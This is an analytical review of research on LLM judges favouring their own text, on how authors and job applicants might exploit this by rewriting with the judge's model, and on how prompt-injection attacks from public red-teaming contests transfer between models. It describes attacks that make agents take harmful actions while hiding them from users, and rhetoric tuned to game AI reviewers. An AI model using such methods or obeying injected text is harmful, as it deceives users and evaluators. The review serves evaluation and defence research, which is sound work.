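Most LLM judges evaluate other models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists uses such as scoring models on benchmarks, supplying the reward signal in training, and helping a model improve its own drafts. Judges also assess people's work. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI provided fully machine-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026. At another conference, ICLR 2026, a detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as AI-generated.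 Some employers use judges to screen résumés, a use discussed in the next section.

A judge either scores each text or picks the better of two. Its picks can depend heavily on which text comes first. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models changed their pick in 55.4% of cases when the same two answers were shown in the opposite order. Researchers therefore usually ask twice, with the order swapped, and either average the two verdicts or discard those that disagree.

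### Separating bias from quality

Suppose a judge prefers its own model's answers to another model's 70% of the time. The judge may be biased, or its model's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by comparing the judge's verdicts with reference judgments from another source. If the reference judgments favour the answers from the judge's model 62% of the time, the judge's bias is 8 percentage points.

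In symbols, let *δ* be the difference in quality between the two answers, *b* the judge's bias towards its own, and *σ* the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The judge picks its own answer with probability *σ*(*δ* + *b*), and an unbiased judge would do so with probability *σ*(*δ*). The measured bias is

average of [*σ*(*δ* + *b*) − *σ*(*δ*)]

In the example, if every pair of answers had the same difference in quality, *b* would be about 0.36. The same *b* would add only about 1.5 points for a model whose answers deserved to win 95% of the time, because its win rate could rise by at most 5 points. The measure therefore understates bias when one model is much better than the other.

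*Beyond the Surface* measured self-preference against the combined verdict of three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. By that standard, Qwen2.5-72B underrated its own answers when comparing them with Llama-3.1-70B's. It preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while the combined verdict favoured them 54.5% of the time. A comparison with the Llama model's judgments alone would have suggested that Qwen was slightly biased towards itself, because the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

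The reference has errors. It agreed with human raters on 74 of 100 pairs, and it put the stronger model's win rate at 66%, compared with the humans' 63%. Several of the larger models in the paper had biases of only two or three points, which could come from errors in the reference.

Awuni and colleagues need no reference because they keep the answer fixed and change the judge. They had four families of open models judge one another's answers. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave Qwen an apparent 16-point bias and Yi none, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. The team then compared the support each family's answers got from its own judge with the support they got from the other three. By this measure, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

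In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was above zero for all eight models, including 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B. In simulated conversations with patients, the average gap was about half as large.

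Win rates alone would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges usually put it first too. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors, but the other judges ranked it even lower. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear which rankings are closer to expert opinion.

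### Why a judge might favour its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They found that the better a model was at recognising its own output, the more it favoured that output. Fine-tuning could make this recognition nearly perfect.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested the idea by disguising the text. Five open models answered reading-comprehension questions and then judged pairs of answers, including pairs in which their own answer was wrong and the other was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and to choose it. The same replacements had a much smaller effect when the judge compared two other models' answers, so a loss of quality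 doesn't explain the result.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge's model paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers had the same style. Self-preference increased, although they had expected it to fall further. Once the styles matched, the judges seem to have chosen the answer whose conclusion matched their own, so style explains only part of self-preference.

Labelling each answer with the model that wrote it does not seem to change the bias much either. When Ansari and colleagues added these labels, the average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

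A second explanation is that judges prefer text that is predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a text's *perplexity* measures how unlikely its words are, on average, under those probabilities. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges rated low-perplexity text higher than humans did, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own writing tends to be predictable to it, so this preference would raise the writing's score even if the judge did not recognise it.

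Awuni and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Judges gave each word or word fragment in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave each one in other families' answers. When the team controlled for predictability, the statistical effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61% but didn't disappear. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since both could have another cause, such as similar training.

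The third explanation is similar training. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge favours a new model if the judge generated the new model's training text. The same happens if the model that generated the text belongs to the judge's family, or if either the judge or that model was built from the other.

*Beyond the Surface* tested the opposite direction by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations. The resulting models had biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions Meta and Alibaba fine-tuned on their own data.

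If the second or third explanation is right, an attacker may not need the judge's exact model. In Awuni's experiment, each judge favoured text from a larger or smaller model in its family, though it was never shown its own output. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families. LLMmap's most common mistake, confusing closely related models, might then make little difference to the attacker.

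### Judging answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used only pairs of answers that were about equally good. They gave 20 models 100 everyday tasks, such as explaining how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then judged its own answer against an equally good one, in both orders, and the team counted how often it chose its own both times.

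They subtracted a baseline to allow for the judge's other tendencies. The baseline was how often the same judge chose a given answer both times when both answers came from other models. The table shows the results for six of the 20 models.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
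| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The team also checked whether each model could judge answers reliably, using pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better. Seven of the 20 picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, so their results are weak evidence about bias. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves and four favoured others by more than 8 points. Better judges were not consistently less biased.

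These figures depend on the two scoring models, whose scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. On a deliberately difficult sample, human experts agreed with the method 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

The baseline also doesn't cancel out a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues meant it to. Its definition counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. It therefore corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour its own.

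The direction of the bias can differ between closely related models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers unusually rarely here, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places higher than the other judges did. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and methods also differed. An attacker would need to test a judge on a similar task before assuming that it favours its own writing.

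Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge compare the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these won overall. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that had strongly favoured themselves. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. The models remained good at picking out clearly better answers, although the method costs more to run. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

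### How much survives a stricter test

Much apparent self-preference is deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues used mathematics, factual and programming questions, whose answers can be checked, and looked at cases where only one answer, the judge's or its competitor's, was right. In these cases, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

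Even the 86% does not prove that the judge favours its own work, because a model that gets a problem wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chooses that answer as often as it chose its own, it is judging badly but not favouring itself.

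They applied this test to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery, Mahbub and both Chen teams, covering 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In the news-summary experiments from Panickssery's paper, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

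The test also explains the most extreme figure in *Beyond the Surface*, a bias of 41.7 points for the tiny model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Roytburg and colleagues found that it chose its own worse answers about half the time, and other models' worse answers just as often, so it was effectively choosing at random. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answers half the time, so it will seem to have a 42-point bias if those answers should win only 8% of the time.

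Some larger models still favoured their own answers under this test. Llama-3.3-70B was 23 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's on general-knowledge questions, though not on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-72B, the gap was about 20 points on both. Each estimate uses only 20 to 58 questions, because strong models make few mistakes.

Roytburg's team tested mostly models from 2024, and nobody has run the same test on the current models in Ansari's experiment. But random judging can't explain all of Ansari's results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5. Claude Opus 5's answers had an average rank of 1.89, so random judging would have made it look biased against itself. Instead, it ranked them even higher than the other judges did.

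### What rewriting gains an attacker

An attacker usually already has a text, such as a product description or a research paper, and wants it to score higher without changing the facts. Identifying the judge's model is worthwhile only if having that model rewrite the text raises the score more than having another model do it. The best evidence comes from AI reviews of research papers.

Papers score higher after a language model rewrites them. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average score of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model polished 40% of the text. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the whole paper with its first AI review and asked for a rewrite, which raised scores by 0.45 points. Part of that gain may come from seeing the first review, which an attacker would not always have. For comparison, AI reviewers using GPT gave papers an average of 7.3, and those using Claude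 gave 6.1.

An LLM judge can score another model's rewrites higher than its own. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers while keeping the methods and results the same. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the writing, such as how strongly the paper claimed to be new or how much it emphasised its best results. When GPT-5.5 was the reviewer, rewrites that made the writing more assertive or elaborate gained an average of 0.09 points if GPT-5.5 wrote them and 0.17 if Opus 4.8 did. With a stricter reviewing prompt, the gains were 0.17 and 0.21. An author who identified the reviewer as GPT-5.5 and switched from Opus to GPT-5.5 for the rewriting would therefore have done slightly worse. GPT-5.5 was the only model that both rewrote and reviewed papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Claude reviewer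 would prefer its own model's rewrites.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) searched for paraphrases of a paper's abstract that would raise its score. Scores were somewhat higher when the same model did the paraphrasing and the reviewing, but the paraphrases also raised scores when other models did the reviewing.

Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing test suggests a limit to the benefit of writing with the same model as the judge. When the judge's model rewrote a correct answer from another model, the judge became less likely to choose it over its own wrong answer. The matching style did not outweigh the judge's disagreement with the conclusion. This limit matters less for an attacker whose text competes with other people's texts rather than the judge's own.

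Other changes may help as much as using the right model. In Ansari's experiment, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, slightly more than the 1.22 places gained from self-preference. The longer answers may have been more complete, so padding a text might not have the same effect.

Knowing the model can still help an author choose a style. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared 504 ICLR papers with versions rewritten to sound more confident. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions higher than the originals, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them lower.

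## Résumé screening: the advantage of using the employer's model

If a job applicant uses a language model to write a résumé and the employer uses the same model to judge it, the model's preference for its own text could affect who gets an interview. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for this preference using real résumés. The models strongly preferred their own text to the applicants' writing, but did not consistently prefer it to other models' text.

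### Rewriting one paragraph

The résumés came from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website, and were written before language models were widely used. They cover 24 occupations, including teachers, chefs and engineers. The team discarded those without a usable summary, which left 2,245.

The researchers changed only the executive summary, the short passage in which applicants describe themselves. Nine models each received every résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words, a limit meant to keep length from deciding the comparison. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama.

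Each model then acted as a judge. It read two summaries of the same person in random order, one of which it had written, and chose the stronger candidate. It did not see the rest of the résumé or any job advertisement.

### The bias against human writing

If a judge picks its own summary with probability *p*, Xu and colleagues define its bias as

bias = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

A model scores zero if it shows no preference and 100% if it always picks its own summary. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over the human-written ones, with scores from 26% to 98%.

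The team controlled for differences in quality with a regression that compares the two summaries in each pair on measurable features, such as length, tone, grammar, and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The coefficient *β* measures the remaining effect of the judge having written one of the summaries, and the adjusted bias is (*e*^*β* − 1)/(*e*^*β* + 1). For GPT-4o, *β* was 2.305, which means odds of ten to one in favour of its own summary and a bias of 82%.

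The adjusted bias was between 67% and 82% for the six largest models, 28% for Mistral-7B, 12% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and about zero for the smallest Llama. Xu and colleagues had given a wider range of 68% to 92% in an October 2025 conference abstract. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a news brief from a research institute Xu belongs to, wrongly presents 67% to 82% as how often the models picked their own résumés. By the paper's formula, they did so about 83% to 91% of the time.

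The regression cannot fully separate bias from quality. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, while some applicants had written only a few words or a vague statement of their goals. In one example, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. Most of the models' versions add facts from elsewhere in the résumé, such as a degree and fluency in two languages. A judge that sees only the summaries could reasonably rate the candidate described in one of those versions as better qualified.

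A second version of the experiment deals with this problem by having the models polish the applicant's own summary, with instructions to add and remove nothing. The bias was smaller but still large. The paper's coefficients imply a bias of 49% for GPT-4o and between 47% and 69% for the six largest models.

The team also recruited 18 people online to judge which of two summaries was better, without knowing who had written each one. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the applicant's.

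These results don't prove that the judges favour their *own* writing rather than AI writing in general. The experiment never had a judge compare the human summary with one by a different model, which would be needed to tell the two apart. Xu and colleagues cite Laurito and colleagues (2025), who found that language models favour text written by language models.

### The bias against other models' writing

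Three of the models also compared their own summaries with each other's. The table shows how much more often each judge picked its own summary, in percentage points. A negative number means the judge picked its rival's more often. The last two columns adjust for measurable differences in the writing, and most of their figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Judge | Rival | Unadjusted | Adjusted, new summaries | Adjusted, polished summaries |
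|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 | +12 | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B | +69 | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | +45 | +5 | −25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | +2 | +6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | +2 | −3 | +33 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own summaries. GPT-4o, which had the strongest bias against human writing, preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. The team found no statistically significant self-preference in any of the three models when it used the human ratings as the standard of quality, but the test was too small to rule it out. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was +13 points, with a margin of error from −22 to +47.

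The unadjusted column matters most to an applicant, who wants to win whether or not the win is deserved. In that column, the two judges other than DeepSeek preferred DeepSeek's new summaries to their own. An applicant who always used DeepSeek would therefore have done at least as well as one who identified the judge and used the same model, so the value of knowing the model, as the first section defined it, was zero. With polished summaries, using the judge's own model might have helped a little against Llama but would have hurt against GPT-4o.

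If most AI judges prefer the writing of certain models, an applicant needs to know which models those are but doesn't need to know which judge the employer uses. The title of *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) suggests that such a preference exists, and that it is independent of candidate quality.

### From pairs to a shortlist

To estimate how the bias could affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. For each run they drew five people from one occupation and entered each person twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the judge's. The judge read all ten summaries in random order and chose four. Because both sets of summaries describe the same five people, an unbiased judge should choose two of each kind on average. The team ran the simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B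 as judges.

The simulation has the judge make a new kind of choice and counts the results, rather than calculating them from the earlier percentages. Averaged over the three judges, applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than those who wrote their own summaries, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the car trade.

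Xu and colleagues give no formula for "more likely", which could mean two things here. In ordinary usage, "60% more likely" means that AI users had a 49% chance of being chosen and the others 31%. But elsewhere in the paper they use the same phrase for a difference in percentage points, which here would make the chances 70% and 10%.

The result also depends on the applicant pool, in which half use the judge's model and half use no AI. The 23% to 60% is therefore the advantage of using the judge's model over writing without AI. It doesn't measure the advantage over using another model. The judge also sees only the summary, without a job advertisement, work history or interview. In a real application, a difference in experience could easily outweigh a difference in wording.

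As more applicants used the model, its users would have less of an advantage over the average applicant, and everyone else would fall further below the average. Suppose that 40% of applicants reach the shortlist, and that users of the judge's model are always 1.6 times as likely to get there as everyone else. If one applicant in ten uses the model, users have a 60% chance and the others 38%. If nine in ten use it, users have a 42% chance, barely above the average, and the others have 26%.

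### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias against human writing. One was a system prompt telling the judge not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written each résumé. The other was a panel in which the judge voted with the two smallest Llama models, which had shown little or no self-preference.

| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With the panel |
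|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The panel cut the bias by more than half for all three judges, while the instruction did so only for Llama. An applicant who correctly identified the judge as Llama-3.3-70B still wouldn't know whether its bias was 79% or 30%, because that depends on whether the hidden system prompt includes the instruction.

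The panel's success is less impressive than it looks, because two small models choosing at random would have achieved most of the reduction in bias. They would outvote the judge only when both disagreed with it, which would happen a quarter of the time. If the judge picked its own summary with probability *p*, the panel would pick that summary with probability ¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*), and its bias would be exactly half the judge's. Random votes would therefore cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to about 41%, compared with the 30% that the panel achieved.

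Coin tosses would also halve the judge's preference for summaries that really are better. The smallest Llama may lack bias only because it can't tell good summaries from bad ones. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the panel chose the better summary, which an employer would need to know before adopting the panel.

### An advantage without an attacker

*AI in recruitment* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Mills & Reeve, cites a survey in which 51% of candidates had used AI to refine their CVs. If most employers' screening tools run on one of a few popular models, many of these applicants will happen to use the same model as the employer. They gain whatever advantage there is without trying to identify the model or manipulate anyone, and the employer can't distinguish them from applicants who chose the model on purpose.

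Applicants who write their own résumés are at a disadvantage, and those who use a less common model may be too. Xu and colleagues warn that unequal access to AI tools could worsen existing inequalities in hiring. They also describe a possible lock-in effect, in which applicants keep adopting the style that the dominant model favors until most résumés read like that model's writing.

An applicant who wants to identify the screening model may find it named in public. According to its website, the recruitment product Talenteria uses OpenAI's models for initial screening. The applicant would still have to learn that the employer uses Talenteria, and the exact model may vary. Talenteria (2026) said in a letter that it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family, that it releases a new version about once a month, and that some customers choose their own OpenAI model.

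Access to the product may be more useful than knowing its model. Privacy International, a campaign group, registered as an employer for free trials of Talenteria and a rival, Manatal, which let it post jobs and see how the products scored different CVs. An applicant with the same access could compare drafts without knowing which model was running, although the real employer's settings might give different scores.

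### Evidence from real screening products

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that employers' automated tools often score and rank CVs before anyone meets the applicant (*How are employers automating their recruitment processes*). But vendors seldom publish their prompts, and outsiders can't predict a product's bias from laboratory results without knowing both the prompts and the model.

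The trials in Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* come closest to testing a real product. The report says that both products gave higher scores to CVs written by ChatGPT than to those written by the organisation's staff. On Talenteria, a staff member's own CV for a technologist job scored between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10, while the ChatGPT version scored between 4.4 and 4.57, even though it had a blank placeholder where the degree should have been.

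Talenteria ran an OpenAI model at the time, so the model scoring ChatGPT's CVs came from the same company as ChatGPT. That fits self-preference, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's CVs matched the job advertisement more closely. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) shows that the staff wrote bare-bones CVs, whereas ChatGPT received the entire advertisement and used its language. Talenteria denies intentionally favouring AI-written CVs, and says that a CV closely tailored to the advertisement may score higher because it contains more matching terms. The trial involved only two people and no CVs from other companies' models, so it can't show which explanation is right.

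The trial also found that scores varied considerably by chance. The same human-written CV for a legal job scored from 5.5 to 7.23 on Talenteria. With a pass mark of 6, which Privacy International used in a later part of the test, chance alone could decide whether the applicant passed.

Tailoring can change rankings even when no language model judges the résumés. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three open models rewrite real résumés to suit job postings, then ranked the applicants by how similar each résumé was to the posting. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. But a check against the original résumés flagged 37% to 74% of the rewritten sentences as unsupported. Removing or replacing the unsupported material eliminated nearly all of the gain in similarity,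 though more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. Xu's experiment could not measure this effect because its judges were not given a job posting.

Studies of actual hiring have looked at other questions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined decisions by several employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, whose algorithms assess how applicants play games rather than what they write. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the fairness of a public employment agency's recruitment process by following candidates through several stages. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) found that algorithmic help with writing résumés increased hiring, but that benefit comes from better writing in general, not from matching the employer's model.

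No field study or audit from 2026 has shown that applicants get more interviews by using the same model as the employer. An auditor could test this on a product without much difficulty by repeating Privacy International's trial, giving several companies' models the same facts and job advertisement, and submitting each résumé many times to average out random variation. If the résumé from the judge's own model scored highest, and a different model's did when the vendor changed the judge, that would be good evidence of self-preference.

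## Prompt-injection competitions: do attacks work on more than one model?

In the résumé experiments, applicants gained little from identifying the judge, because all three judges favoured the same model's writing. Attackers would also gain little from identifying the model if one prompt injection worked on every model. Two large public competitions collected thousands of successful injections, and their organisers then tried many of them on other models.

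### Thirteen models without names

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with help from the British and American governments' AI institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios, in which an agent used online tools, worked on software, or operated a computer through screenshots. The participant controlled one piece of material that the agent would read, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to hide the action from the user.

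The site disguised the models' names differently for each participant. But participants could attack the same unnamed model repeatedly and adjust to its replies, so they could tailor an attack to a model without identifying it. The contest therefore doesn't compare attackers who knew which model they faced with attackers who didn't. It does show how far the models' weaknesses overlap, which determines how much an attacker could gain by knowing a model's name.

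Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two main rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios, but against Opus in only 13. The model's maker seemed to matter more than its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score similarly on a difficult science test, yet attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US institute that took part, suggests that companies use such comparisons when choosing a model for an agent.

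Real attackers would probably do worse than the participants, who saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their additional filters. Anthropic, whose model did best, proposed the competition, though OpenAI and Meta also contributed.

### Replaying the successful attacks

To test whether attacks transferred between models, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models and two others, leaving out the screenshot scenarios for models that can't read images.

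| Attacks that had worked on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 50% in the first row is a repeat rate, meaning how often attacks worked again when the organisers retried them on the same model. Attacks often failed on the retry, and the repeat rate for the Claude and GPT models was 50% or more. An attack that works half the time on a second model may therefore work as well there as on the first.

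Across the whole set, attacks succeeded on average 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues warn that most of the set consists of attacks originally aimed at weaker models. It includes 344 originally aimed at Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 at Opus. If the set had included equal numbers for all 13 models, the attacks originally aimed at Opus would alone have brought the average success rate against it to about 4%.

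They also warn that participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to use on others. This may make transfer look more common than it would be among attacks that people developed separately. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a small group also had a large influence.

### Strong attacks or easy scenarios

Most of the table fits a simple theory in which every attack has a strength, every model has a resistance, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Attacks that beat the most resistant model would then beat all the others, while attacks that work on weak models would seldom work on strong ones. If the theory explained all the results, an attacker with a strong attack would gain nothing from knowing the model, because the strongest attack would be the best choice against every model.

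*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry in agents that browse the web. Injections that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that hijacked DeepSeek-R1.

However, differences between scenarios could explain part of this pattern. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, and any model may be easy to fool in those. If so, the 44 attacks would do well on other models partly because of the scenarios they were used in. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would separate the two explanations, but the table combines all the scenarios.

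Attacks that worked on Opus, the most robust model, failed between 19% and 56% of the time on the other models, and in most scenarios nobody had a successful attack on Opus to reuse. These results don't fully support the claim in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything.

### Attacks that work widely and attacks that don't

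The best evidence for a universal attack is a group of 63 texts by one participant that differ by only a few words or a sentence. Together they succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models, but 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations. The group shows that one idea can work in many cases with small changes, but it doesn't show that one text works on all nine models in any given scenario.

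At the other extreme, 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL failed on every closed model. Dziemian explains that Gray Swan published these attacks because they posed no danger to proprietary systems, so they are not a random sample. Still, they make up about a third of the 276 Qwen attacks in the replayed set, so at least that share failed on every closed model when tried once.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Most successful attacks were closely fitted to one task and one model, but a significant minority worked on several tasks and models with minimal changes. One text succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B with only the requested action changed.

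An injection that refers to a particular appointment will fail in a scenario without that appointment, whichever model is running, so its failure doesn't show that it only works on one model. The replays are better evidence of whether attacks transfer between models. In both 2025 and 2026, attacks on robust models transferred well to weaker ones, but attacks succeeded most often on the models they were designed for. An attacker who knows which model a product uses and has a collection of attacks that worked on it would therefore have some advantage.

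### New models and old attacks

Gray Swan held more competitions in 2026 and selected attacks that transferred well between the models tested. Trying these attacks on models outside the competitions shows what an attacker can achieve with good general-purpose attacks, without doing any work on the target model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, gives results for 1,130 such attacks. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time on Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the rates were 20.0% on Sol, 30.4% on GPT-5.6 Terra, 43.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.0% on Opus 5. The success rate therefore depends on the exact version of a model as well as its family.

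By September the set had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time on that model, 9.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% on most of the other companies' models. The rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, up from 2.0% on the smaller set. Anthropic published these comparisons and sells the Claude models in them, although Gray Swan ran the September tests. The other companies' public services may have had filters that the Claude models lacked.

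Even attacks chosen because they transfer well have low success rates on new models when the attacker gets only one try. Anthropic also says that models attacked in the competitions usually do worse on these tests, because participants often tailored their attacks to those models. It therefore leaves them out of its comparison, so it gives no estimate of how much tailoring raises an attack's success rate.

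The tests also include a real example of the routing problem that LLMmap's experiments left out. In roughly half of the coding runs, Fable 5.1's safety filters sent the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an attacker who had correctly identified the product as Fable 5.1 would often have been attacking Opus 4.8. This made no difference here because attacks succeeded less than 0.1% of the time on either model.

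### Family resemblance

An attacker who can identify only a product's model family may still benefit. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, for instance Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the 2026 replay, attacks developed against Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to exceed a 10% success rate on Opus 4.5. Shared origins could explain that, but so could Sonnet's robustness. Attacks developed against Haiku 4.5, which is also a Claude model, did not reach 10%.

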